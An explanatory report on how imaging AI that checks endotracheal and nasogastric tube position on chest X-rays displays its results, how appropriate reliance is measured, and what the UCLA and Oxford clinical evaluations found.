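# Do anatomical overlays and colour-coded verdicts from imaging AI help clinicians trust it appropriately?

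## Checking a breathing tube on an X-ray and relying on AI appropriately

Imaging AI is software that analyses medical images and marks what it finds in them, such as a tumour or a fracture. Most of these products leave the final decision to a clinician, so they need to display their result. Many draw a box, an outline or a coloured layer on the patient's image. Some add a verdict on the whole case, often green for correct or normal and red for a problem. The usual argument for the drawing is that clinicians can check it against the image, follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance.

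Software that checks endotracheal tubes is a good case for examining the argument because its verdict depends on a few landmarks that anyone can point to. An endotracheal tube (ETT) is a breathing tube that a clinician passes through the mouth or nose into the windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for the patient. On a chest X-ray, the software locates the tube and the carina, the point where the windpipe forks into the two main airways. It then marks both on the image and gives a verdict on whether the tube's tip is at the right depth.

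### How deep the tube should sit

More than 60% of critically ill patients need a breathing tube, according to Novak and colleagues (2025), who tested an imaging AI program with British clinicians. The bedside team must first check that the tube has entered the windpipe and not the gullet. *Position Classification of the Endotracheal Tube with Automatic Segmentation of the Trachea* lists capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath, among the best methods for this. Capnography can't rule out that the tube has gone too far, because a tube that is too deep still carries exhaled gas from one lung. Listening to the chest often misses this too. Brunel, Coleman and colleagues (1989), in *Assessment of routine chest roentgenograms and the physical examination*, found that 60% of the tubes that had slipped into the main airway of one lung were in patients with equal breath sounds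 on both sides.

A tube that is too low enters one of the two main bronchi, usually the right. The ventilator then overinflates that lung while the other collapses. The patient's oxygen level can fall, air can escape into the chest cavity (a pneumothorax), and some patients die. A tube that is too high can injure the vocal cords or leak around its cuff, the inflatable balloon that seals the windpipe. It can also slip out, leaving the patient without a secure airway until someone puts it back, in a hurry and under worse conditions than the first time.

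The common rule for adults puts the tip of the tube 3 to 7 cm above the carina with the head in a neutral position. The rule gives a range because the tip moves with the neck. *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset*, a paper describing a public collection of labelled X-rays, explains that the tip descends when the neck bends forward and rises when it bends back. *Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* puts the movement at about 2 cm either way. A tip at 5 cm therefore stays between 3 and 7 cm as the neck moves, while a tip at 2 cm could drop to the carina. *Chest X-ray Interpretation* advises looking for the jawbone on the film to judge the neck's position, then correcting the measurement by up to 2 cm.

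The limits of the zone are a convention, though, and differ between sources. *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube position with near infrared light* gives 2 to 5 cm as the ideal. Novak and colleagues count a tube as misplaced outside 3 to 7 cm, but as critically misplaced only below 2 cm or above 8 cm. A tip at 2.5 cm is ideal by the first standard and misplaced by the second, so some of the errors attributed to the AI or the clinician in an experiment depend on which limits the experimenters chose.

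Misplacement is common enough to justify a routine check. Staff repositioned the tube after the X-ray in 14% of patients in a study by Brunel and colleagues, and estimates for tubes placed outside the operating theatre are as high as 25%. The American College of Radiology's *Intensive Care Unit Patients* gives a portable chest X-ray after placing a support device its top rating, "usually appropriate".

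It matters who reads the X-ray first. In *Integration and evaluation of chest X-ray artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Wong, Homer and colleagues (2023) describe how these X-rays are handled at their own hospital, part of the University of California, Los Angeles. Once the image reaches the hospital's archive, two people read it separately. The intensive care physician opens it at the bedside within minutes and can move a misplaced tube at once. A radiologist writes the formal report and often telephones if the tube is in the wrong place. A large hospital's intensive care units can produce hundreds of these X-rays a day, so waiting for the report is not always practical. Wong and colleagues see potential for harm when the report is late or the message doesn't get through.

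The physician who acts first has a difficult image to read, because tubes show up faintly on bedside films, wires and other devices lie across them, and very sick patients are hard to position. In eight French intensive care units, 110 residents judged 81.4% of tube positions correctly on films that each showed a breathing tube and a feeding tube, according to an abstract in *Proceedings of Reanimation 2022, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2022). Nurses who had recently taken a 110-minute class did slightly better, at 84.6%. Such readers could clearly use help, but they may lack the skill to notice when that help is wrong.

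### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Human-factors researchers encountered this problem in cockpits and factories long before imaging AI. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* (relying on a machine too much) from *disuse* (neglecting a machine that could have helped). Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring and can bias their decisions. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often multiply because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Roughly six in seven breathing tubes are well placed, so an alarm for misplaced tubes has the same difficulty.

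Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, open with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. To explain why people make each kind of error, Lee and See needed to distinguish trust from reliance.

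They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that another agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect this process. An intensive care physician may have little trust in the tube software and still accept its verdict because another patient is deteriorating. The same physician may trust the software in general but overrule it on a film where the drawn carina is plainly in the wrong place. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

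Lee and See also gave the field its terms for describing appropriate trust. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's ability, and distrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how closely a person's trust follows differences in that ability. A physician whose trust is right on average, but who trusts the software equally on a clear film and on one where wires hide the carina, has good calibration and poor resolution. *Specificity* concerns trust in individual parts of a system. A physician might trust the software to find the tip of the tube but doubt that it can find the carina. A drawing of both landmarks lets the physician judge each one separately, which a red or green signal alone does not.

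Later researchers tend to use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right, a sense that also includes resolution. A tube display requires this kind of trust.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviours that an experimenter can count. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Another is that the clinician misread the film in the same way as the AI. Anchoring is a more general tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer one sees. A clinician who sees the verdict together with the film may anchor on the AI. A clinician who reads the film alone first may anchor on that reading instead, and reject a correct verdict because of it.

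Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire, but a high score does not show that the trust is appropriate, because someone who follows all of an AI system's advice can score as highly as someone who follows only the good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. The scores are only partly related to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. When trust is rated only once, at the end of a session, researchers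 also cannot tell whether it rose or fell with anything during the session.

### Two rates for measuring reliance

Counting decisions can also mislead. When the software correctly marks a tube as well placed and the physician's final answer agrees, the physician may have relied on the AI or may have already reached that answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. They then set aside every case in which the first answer matches the advice, because those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI, and this leaves two groups of cases.

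In one group the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Call the number of such cases *C*, and the number in which the person switches to the right answer *c*. In the other group the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Call the number of these cases *W*, and the number in which the person keeps the right answer *k*. Then:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = *c* / *C*

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = *k* / *W*

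Both RAIR and RSR run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. On this narrow definition, under-reliance is 1 − RAIR and over-reliance is 1 − RSR. Tubes add a small complication because the answer often has three values (too high, correct, too low), so a physician and the software can both be wrong in different ways. Neither formula covers such cases.

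*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the pair into a single figure by dividing RAIR by the over-reliance rate. This ratio is useful for ranking systems but loses information. Someone who corrects 40% of their mistakes and follows 20% of the bad advice scores 2. Someone who corrects 80% and follows 40% gets the same score, although the difference between them matters in a hospital.

Keeping the two rates separate matters because average accuracy and over-reliance can rise together. In an invented example, a physician reads 100 films without help and gets 75 right. The AI is right on 85 of the films and wrong on 15. The physician had misread 20 of the 85 (*C* = 20) and correctly read 10 of the 15 (*W* = 10). The physician then sees the AI's advice in one of two displays, and changes an answer only when the advice disagrees with it.

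| Invented example, 100 films | Display A: verdict alone | Display B: verdict with drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Misread films corrected after right advice (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| RAIR | 40% | 80% |
| Correct readings kept despite wrong advice (of 10) | 8 | 4 |
| RSR | 80% | 40% |
| Over-reliance (1 − RSR) | 20% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 85% |

Final accuracy is the 75 unaided correct readings, plus the mistakes the AI helped to correct, minus the correct readings it led the physician to change. That gives 75 + 8 − 2 = 81 for display A and 75 + 16 − 6 = 85 for display B. With display B, the physician is misled by wrong advice three times as often as with display A, and ends at 85%, the same accuracy as the software alone. A study that measured only accuracy would still recommend display B.

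Whether display B helps also depends on the mix of films. If the physician's habits stay the same but *C* is 10 and *W* is 20, display A leaves accuracy at 75% and display B lowers it to 71%. The mix could change this way if the hospital bought a new X-ray machine on which the software did badly.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the person follows it in a share *A* of cases chosen blindly, the expected accuracy when there are two possible answers is

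*A* · *p* + (1 − *A*) · (1 − *p*)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its advice can expect to be right in 58% of cases. If a new display leads the same person to follow 90% of the advice, that rises to 66% without any improvement in judgement. Following more of the advice in this way can never raise accuracy above the AI's own 70%, so a team that does better than its AI alone gives stronger evidence of discernment than a team that merely improves.

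*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off like the one in the invented example. People who saw explanations containing examples had a RAIR between 0.3 and 32.9% higher than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. Their RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. These intervals are too wide to show how large the trade-off was. When RAIR rises and RSR falls, the display has mostly made people readier to follow the AI. Discernment improves only if one rate rises and the other doesn't fall.

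### What a study must contain to show better calibration

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure in an experiment that is a useful model, although its subject was far from medicine. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR barely differed, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it. The highlighting therefore seems to have reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this effect.

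Three features of the design made that result possible, and a study of tube displays needs all of them.

**Cases with wrong advice.** Only films on which the AI errs can reveal over-reliance, and only those that the clinician would have read correctly count towards RSR. In the invented example, that was 10 films in 100. A more accurate AI would leave fewer, and a study of ordinary size may contain almost none. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI with 86% accuracy but picked the hotel reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. However, people adjust to the quality of the advice they get, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which participants under-relied on weaker aids. A clinician who notices that the software is wrong on half the films will soon trust it less than a clinician on a ward would have reason to. The hotel-review experiment gave no feedback during the main task,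 which probably reduced this effect. Studies need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an average over a mixture that the experimenters chose has little meaning outside the experiment.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step procedure like the one above, recording people's answers before and after they saw the advice. This links each change of answer to the advice that came just before it. It also invites anchoring, because people who have given an answer may defend it, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the AI's output appears. Radiology studies often use another method. Novak and colleagues had 18 clinicians read the whole set of films without AI, wait four weeks, and read it again with the overlay. The gap reduces anchoring by weakening readers' memory of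 their first answers. But people sometimes read the same difficult film differently a month later, and some of those changes will look like reliance on the AI. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so any improvement from practice would be credited to the AI.

Comparing no AI with a full display tests all its elements together, so it cannot show whether a gain came from the drawn carina, the distance in centimetres or the colour. To learn what the drawing does, a study has to show clinicians the same verdicts on the same films and vary only whether the drawing appears. The choice of participants also matters. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, who have no trained reading of their own to fall back on.

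*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four displays of AI advice, which came either as one fused recommendation or broken into parts, and either with or without a written explanation. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was fused and by 3.8 points when it was in parts. This gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable change. Breaking the advice into parts came with a measurable fall in how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong.

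## How the AI gets from anatomy to a coloured verdict

Anyone checking the depth of a breathing tube has to find the tube's tip and the carina before comparing their positions. Software can follow the same steps, or it can learn to label a whole film "misplaced" without locating the carina. The two approaches may reach the same verdict, but only the first can mark the carina for the clinician to check.

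The tube checker that Wong and colleagues put into use at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) locates the anatomy first. It runs on SimpleMind, an open-source framework that combines written rules with neural networks, which are programs that learn tasks, such as marking the pixels that belong to a windpipe, from labelled examples. In *SimpleMind Adds Thinking to Deep Neural Networks*, Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown (2022) explain that they did not train a single network to recognise misplaced tubes because examples are uncommon and hard to collect, and because users could not see how such a network had reached its answer. An error can also kill a patient, so the software has to be reliable about the landmarks as well as the tube.

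### Choosing plausible candidates

Four neural networks process the film. One marks the windpipe, one gives a position for the carina, and two mark the tube. In their 2023 workshop paper, *Implementing Trustworthy AI in Real-World Medical Imaging Using the SimpleMind Software Environment*, Brown, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues report that they trained the networks on 1,488 X-rays of intensive care patients and kept another 512 for testing.

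Networks like these sometimes mark a patch of the image that cannot be the right object. SimpleMind handles this with a knowledge base, a set of readable text files that describe each object's expected size, shape, brightness and position relative to other objects. The software uses the expected positions to narrow where each network searches. It then scores each marked patch by how well it fits the description and keeps the best match.

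Choi and colleagues give some of these scoring rules for a different application, which finds kidneys on CT scans. A candidate for the left kidney scores 1 for its level in the body if its centre is within 30 mm of the right kidney's level. Beyond that, the score falls linearly to 0 at 100 mm. The volume score rises from 0 to 1 as the volume increases from 0 to 150 cubic centimetres. A candidate of 120 cubic centimetres whose centre is 65 mm above the right kidney's level therefore scores 0.8 for volume and 0.5 for level.

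A candidate's overall score is the lowest of its individual scores (here 0.5, if no other score is lower), so a perfect shape can't make up for an impossible position. In one of the printed kidney scans, the network had marked an extra region detached from both kidneys, and this step removed it. The software can also reject every candidate and leave the object unidentified.

### Two estimates of the carina

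An error in the carina's position moves both limits of the safe zone, the stretch of windpipe where the tip should lie. SimpleMind therefore estimates the position in two ways. The carina network gives a point directly. The windpipe network gives an outline, and its lower end, where the windpipe forks, gives a second estimate. The knowledge base requires the two estimates to agree. If they don't, the software reports that it cannot reliably identify the carina and does not measure from it.

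Such a comparison catches an error in one estimate but not an error that both share, and both networks learned from the same 1,488 films. If the people who labelled those films marked the carina lower than a radiologist would, both networks could learn to place it too low. Radiologists found that the software tended to place the carina lower than they did, and Wong and colleagues suspect a labelling difference of this kind. Wires or other devices also obscured the carina in most of those films.

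On one film in their paper, the software found the tip correctly but placed the carina about 1 cm too low, and it passed a misplaced tube as correct. The two estimates must have agreed well enough, since the software computed a safe zone. Placing the carina 1 cm too low means that a zone meant to cover 3 to 7 cm covers 2 to 6 cm above the true carina. A tip at 2.5 cm then counts as correct, and a well-placed tip at 6.5 cm triggers an alert.

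### From the safe zone to the colour

Once the software has a carina, the remaining steps are geometry. The safe zone is the part of the windpipe that lies between 3 and 7 cm above the carina, measured vertically on the image. The software checks whether the tip is inside the zone and whether the tube's whole path stays inside the windpipe. The check on the path is there to catch a tube that has gone into the gullet. The written rule is:

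*correct placement* = (tip inside the safe zone) **and** (path inside the windpipe)

In Choi and colleagues' published examples, the overlay is green when the placement passes and red when the tip lies outside the zone.

The rule doesn't account for the position of the patient's neck. If the neck is bent back on the film and the tip is 4 cm above the carina, the verdict is green, but the tip could be only about 2 cm above it once the head returns to neutral. The drawn landmarks don't show that the measurement needs correcting.

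An intermediate overlay is a drawing of something the AI located on the way to its answer, such as the tube tip or the carina. SimpleMind computes its verdict from the positions of these objects, so someone who knew where it had placed the tube, windpipe and carina could apply the rule by hand and would always get the same verdict. If the carina is drawn in the wrong place, a clinician who notices has a direct reason to doubt the colour.

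The final step, from landmarks to verdict, is easy to inspect, but the landmarks themselves come from a neural network. An overlay can show where the network placed the carina, but not why it placed it there.

### Networks that output the verdict directly

By contrast, one AI for checking feeding tubes was tested without an anatomical overlay. These tubes run through the nose and gullet into the stomach, and the dangerous error is a tube that enters the airway. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of networks on 7,081 labelled X-rays to output the probabilities that a tube was in a satisfactory position, malpositioned, or in a bronchus. In their reader experiment, junior physicians saw these three probabilities above an unmarked X-ray, so they had to find the reason for a high bronchus probability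 themselves.

Drozdov and colleagues also had to collect enough examples of the rare error. From more than 1.1 million chest X-rays, they used 481 with a feeding tube in a bronchus to train and test the networks. SimpleMind needs fewer examples of misplacement because the written rule defines it, and a film with a well-placed tube is just as useful for learning where the carina is.

A network that outputs the verdict directly may also pick up information unrelated to the tube. Drozdov and colleagues examined the numerical summary of each film that their networks produced just before the final answer. The manufacturer of the X-ray machine, the patient's age and the hospital department together explained 20% of the variation in these summaries, while the tube's position category explained 58%. This does not prove that the networks based any answer on the manufacturer, but a clinician could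 not tell from the displayed probabilities if they had. In SimpleMind, a change of X-ray machine can alter the verdict only by altering what the software locates, and an overlay can show those locations.

Some systems compute the verdict from both the landmarks they draw and the original film. *Deep Learning–Based Localization and Detection of Malpositioned Nasogastric Tubes* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes one for feeding tubes. One network marks the tube, its tip, the lungs and the diaphragm. Another takes those markings and the film and outputs the probability that the tube is misplaced. The system also produces a heatmap, a coloured layer showing which pixels most influenced the output. The drawn tube and tip would look much like SimpleMind's to a clinician, but the verdict can also depend on anything else in the film.

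Wang and colleagues' results show that verdicts can be accurate even when the AI draws the tube's tip in the wrong place. On films from one of their test hospitals, the drawn tip was an estimated 2.83 cm from the true tip. The verdicts separated misplaced tubes from well-placed ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only six of the films showed a misplaced tube, so that score is uncertain. Still, a clinician who rejected the verdicts because of the drawn tip would usually have been wrong. An error of nearly 3 cm would often change the UCLA tube checker's verdict, however, because its safe zone is 4 cm long.

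Developers can also add rules to a network that classifies films directly. Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024), in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, tested models with and without such rules. Their models sorted tubes into normal, borderline and abnormal. A green or red overlay has no borderline category, so under SimpleMind's rule, a tip at 2.9 cm and a tip below the carina both fail.

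### What the physicians at UCLA saw

Choi and colleagues illustrate each tube example with four images: the original film, a contrast-enhanced copy with the windpipe marked, the safe zone with the tip, and the final green or red overlay. The captions describe only the final overlay as the output presented to the physician, and Brown and colleagues call the middle two images internal results. The captions in *SimpleMind*, the 2023 journal version of the technical report, make the same distinction. Physicians therefore probably did not receive the image that shows the software's reasoning most clearly, with the tip inside or outside a marked zone.

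Wong and colleagues, who describe the software in clinical use, list different elements. The physician received the tube's path, the distance from tip to carina in centimetres, and a short message:

- "Found" meant that the software had located the tip inside the safe zone.
- "Position Alert" meant that the tip lay outside the zone, or that the software had failed to determine the zone.
- "Not Found" meant that the software had detected no tube.

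Neither their text nor their captions mention colour. But Brown and colleagues report on the same 214 clinical X-rays, and their captions describe the output shown to the physician as a green or red overlay. The display was therefore most likely a coloured overlay of the tube's path with a distance and a message. The radiologists could evidently tell where the software had put the carina, since they reported that it was often placed too low. A physician who knew the distance and the usual limits could repeat the depth check without seeing the safe zone.

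The software shows "Position Alert" either when the tip is outside the zone, in which case the physician may need to move the tube, or when it could not determine the zone, in which case the physician needs to measure the film by hand. Choi and colleagues present the carina check as a way for the software to report its failures, but the physician sees the same message for such a failure as for a misplaced tube. "Found" appears only when the software has located both the tube and the zone and the tip is inside the zone.

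This arrangement is cautious because a failed measurement leads to an alert rather than reassurance. Radiology Business' *AI inspects endotracheal tube placement on chest X-rays* quotes the developers as willing to accept false alarms to catch misplaced tubes. It is less clear which colour accompanied a failed carina check, since the red examples that Choi and colleagues and Brown and colleagues print all show tubes too high or too low.

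When the developers tested the software on the 512 films they had kept back, they judged the overlay accurate in 454, or 89%. That figure includes 221 films with no breathing tube, on which the software correctly drew nothing. Among the 285 films that did show a tube, the overlay was accurate in 233, or 82%, which is the relevant figure for a physician checking a patient who has just received a tube.

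Physicians at UCLA also saw a contrast-enhanced copy of the film, on which the software placed its overlay. The developers had prepared this copy for the neural networks and kept it because human observers found it useful. The original film remained available beside it. Faint tubes may be easier to see on the enhanced copy even if the physician ignores the AI's markings, so comparing this display with the original film alone could not show whether the overlay itself helped.

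### Products that leave the verdict to the reader

GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite locates the tube and measures its position but does not give a verdict on its placement. The company's 2021 submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics reproduces online, lists an overlay of the tube, its tip and the carina, together with the vertical distance between tip and carina. It lists no category such as "correct" or "misplaced". GE HealthCare says the clinician uses the measurements to determine whether the tube is correctly placed.

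This gives the reader more work but also more freedom. A physician whose hospital prefers 2 to 5 cm can apply those limits to GE's distance, and one who sees that the neck is bent can adjust for it. But GE's display doesn't warn a physician who misremembers the limits. UCLA's system applies the limits in its knowledge base before it shows its message.

A printed distance can also look more exact than it is. GE HealthCare gives the average error as less than 1 mm. But according to the 2021 submission, the software measures the distance in the plane of the X-ray detector. It does not correct for magnification caused by the patient's size and the distance to the X-ray source, or for rotation of the patient or the tube, so the number can match the image closely and still differ from the distance inside the patient.

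GE's overlay also appears sooner than UCLA's. It shows on the X-ray machine's monitor within seconds, so staff may see it before anyone has read the film. UCLA's takes 3 to 4 minutes to appear after the film reaches the hospital's archive, so a physician who opens the film at once may already have formed an opinion. Because people tend to anchor on their first impression, staff using GE's product could lean towards the AI's answer, while physicians at UCLA could lean towards their own.

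A system from the Korean company Lunit locates the tube's tip and the carina, gives a probability score for the tube and for the carina, and measures both the straight-line and the vertical distance between tip and carina. In an example published by Imaging Technology News (2023), the straight-line distance was 2.5 cm, which on its own suggests a tube slightly too low. The vertical distance was −1.4 cm, which meant that the tip had passed the carina. Showing only the straight-line distance would have hidden this critical error, but drawing both landmarks would have made it obvious. The researchers who evaluated the system used a range of 3 to 7 cm to judge placement, and the published account mentions no coloured verdict.

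Lunit's general chest X-ray product works differently. In a Singapore clinic that began using it in January 2025, doctors saw a heatmap beside a table of abnormalities, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*. The software also sorted whole films into normal and abnormal. Findings about one Lunit display may not apply to the other.

GE has since extended its approach to feeding tubes. The summary from the US regulator, the FDA (2026), lists an overlay of the tube, its tip, its side port (an opening near the tip), the diaphragm and the airways. It lists no measurements and, again, no verdict. The overlay lets the reader see whether the tube has entered a bronchus or continued below the diaphragm. The software, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, appears to be the product in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite 3.0 Software* (2026),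 which reports the company's announcement of 17 November. Murphy (2026), in *FDA clears GE HealthCare's imaging-AI feeding tube detection software*, adds that the software runs on mobile X-ray machines without an internet connection.

Other companies and hospitals are working on the same problem. Qure.ai's qXR-BT automatically measures breathing tubes, including those that enter through an opening in the neck, according to Medical Device Network. The company's newer qXR-Detect highlights and categorises findings on chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* lists "hardware" among its categories, but highlighting a tube as hardware is a much smaller claim than judging its depth. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray ...* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for a randomised trial in Taiwan of software that detects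 misplaced breathing and feeding tubes.

The systems differ enough that a study of one tests only some elements of another:

| System | Marked on the film | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA breathing-tube checker | Tube path | Tip-to-carina distance | One of three messages; green or red overlay, according to Brown and colleagues |
| GE breathing-tube software | Tube, tip, carina | Vertical tip-to-carina distance | None listed |
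| GE feeding-tube software | Tube, tip, side port, diaphragm, airways | None | None listed |
| Lunit breathing-tube system | Tip, carina | Straight-line and vertical tip-to-carina distance | None described |
| Feeding-tube networks of Drozdov and colleagues | Nothing | None | Probabilities of three positions |
| Feeding-tube system of Wang and colleagues | Tube, tip, lungs, diaphragm, heatmap | None | Probability of misplacement |

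## What happened when clinicians used tube overlays

Two published evaluations showed clinicians breathing-tube overlays. At UCLA, intensive care physicians saw an overlay and a verdict while caring for real patients, but researchers did not record their decisions. In Oxford, researchers recorded thousands of decisions, but the GE HealthCare display they used had no verdict. Neither evaluation therefore measured how a green or red verdict changes a clinician's decision about a breathing tube.

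### Seventeen months at UCLA

From June 2021 to November 2022, intensive care physicians at UCLA could use the tube checker by ordering an X-ray with a special code. Wong and colleagues gave the code only to physicians taking part in the evaluation, who used it for 214 X-rays, or about three a week. The physicians chose the patients, so these X-rays may have been easier or harder than the average X-ray from the same units.

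Wong and colleagues compared the software's message on each film with the radiologist's report:

| Radiology report | "Position Alert" or "Not Found" | "Found" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube misplaced | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Tube correctly placed | 29 | 161 | 190 |
| Total | 50 | 164 | 214 |

The software was correct in 42% of its alerts and 98% of its "Found" messages. It detected 21 of the 24 misplaced tubes, or 88%, compared with 95% in the developers' earlier test. The drop could be due to chance, because with only 24 misplaced tubes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

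Seven of the 29 false alerts were "Not Found" messages on films where wires overlapped the tube. This error is easy to recognise, because a physician who ordered an X-ray to check a tube knows the patient has one. The other 22 were "Position Alert" messages that wrongly reported a misplaced tube, mostly because other devices hid the carina or the tip. At most 21 "Position Alert" messages were correct, slightly less than half of the total.

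Nobody knows how the physicians responded to those odds. Intensive care physicians at UCLA do not write down their own reading of an X-ray, so Wong and colleagues could not compare it with the software's message or the radiologist's report. They reviewed later X-rays, and their printed examples show tubes in a better position after an alert. But the physician may have acted on the alert, on their own reading or on a telephone call from the radiologist. The most direct evidence of over-reliance would be physicians moving well-placed tubes after a false alert, but Wong and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

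### Radiologists could see the overlay too

The radiologists who wrote the reference reports could see the same overlay, and Wong and colleagues asked them to state in each report whether the overlay was consistent with their interpretation. This risks anchoring, because a radiologist who sees where the software marked the carina may accept a position they would not have chosen alone. The software's error then appears in the report, and the table counts the film as a success.

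A few such films would noticeably lower the share of misplaced tubes that the software caught. If "Found" messages had led the radiologists to overlook three more misplaced tubes, the software would have caught 21 of 27, or 78% instead of 88%. The share of "Found" messages that were right would fall only from 98% to 96%.

The later X-rays gave only partial protection against this problem, because Wong and colleagues reviewed them when the software had raised an alert. They would not have checked a misplaced tube that both the software and the radiologist had passed. Treating a later repositioning as confirmation of an alert is also partly circular, since the alert may have prompted the repositioning.

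Sometimes the radiologist dictated the report before the overlay arrived and added the comparison later. Those reports would make a cleaner reference, but the published table combines them with the others. The radiologists did not accept everything the overlays showed, since they objected to where the software had drawn the carina on some films.

The reports may also have made the software look worse than it was. Radiologists used their clinical judgement, so one could have accepted the position of a tube 2.5 cm above the carina, which the software correctly located outside its 3 to 7 cm zone. In the developers' earlier test, which applied fixed limits to measured distances, 15% of tubes counted as misplaced, compared with 11% in clinical use. Wong and colleagues think the change of standard may have contributed to the difference.

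### Seven questionnaires

Wong and colleagues also invited all 17 clinicians who had used the software to rate it. Three radiologists and four intensive care physicians replied. Five of these seven had reviewed more than 20 films with the AI, and two of those five had reviewed more than 50.

Clinicians rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 4.1 for whether the output agreed with their own assessment and 4.0 for whether it increased their confidence. Productivity had the lowest average, 3.1, and received the only individual rating below 3 in the survey. Satisfaction averaged 3.7 among the six who rated it.

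The drawn tube scored 4.0 for being helpful or appropriate, and the messages scored 3.9. That difference equals one point on one questionnaire, which is too small to show which part of the display clinicians valued more. Ten users did not reply, and users who disliked the software or had stopped using it may have been less likely to answer.

Even a complete set of replies could not have shown whether physicians' trust was calibrated. A physician who became more confident on every film, including the 32 where the software and the report disagreed, could have rated their confidence 4, and so could one who became more confident only when the software was right. To tell them apart, Wong and colleagues would have needed a confidence rating for each film and a record of whether the software was right on it.

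### The Oxford reader study

Novak and colleagues recorded a decision for every X-ray a clinician read. Their 18 readers came from four British hospitals, with three from each of six groups: intensive care, anaesthetics, emergency medicine, radiology, radiography and advanced practitioners in anaesthetics. Each read 400 X-rays without AI and again with it, for a total of 14,400 readings. The researchers dropped one X-ray from the analysis because it showed no breathing tube.

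Readers used an on-screen tool to measure the distance from the tube's tip to the carina on every film, then classified the tube as too high, well positioned or too low, and rated their confidence. In the second round they also saw GE HealthCare's overlay and its measured distance, which they still had to judge for themselves.

The reference standard was stronger than at UCLA. Thoracic radiologists independently marked the tube tip and the carina on each film, measured the distance and applied the 3 to 7 cm rule. When two of them classified a film differently, another radiologist decided the classification.

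| Films | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
| All critically misplaced tubes | 79.3% | 89.0% | +9.7 |
| Critically high (more than 8 cm above the carina) | 52.0% | 77.5% | +25.5 |
| Critically low (less than 2 cm above the carina) | 88.9% | 93.1% | +4.2 |

Judging by the percentages in the table, tubes that were too high made up only about a quarter of the critically misplaced tubes but accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Without AI, readers misclassified nearly half of these high tubes. Readers already recognised most critically low tubes without AI, so they had less room to improve, and their gain on those tubes was of borderline statistical significance.

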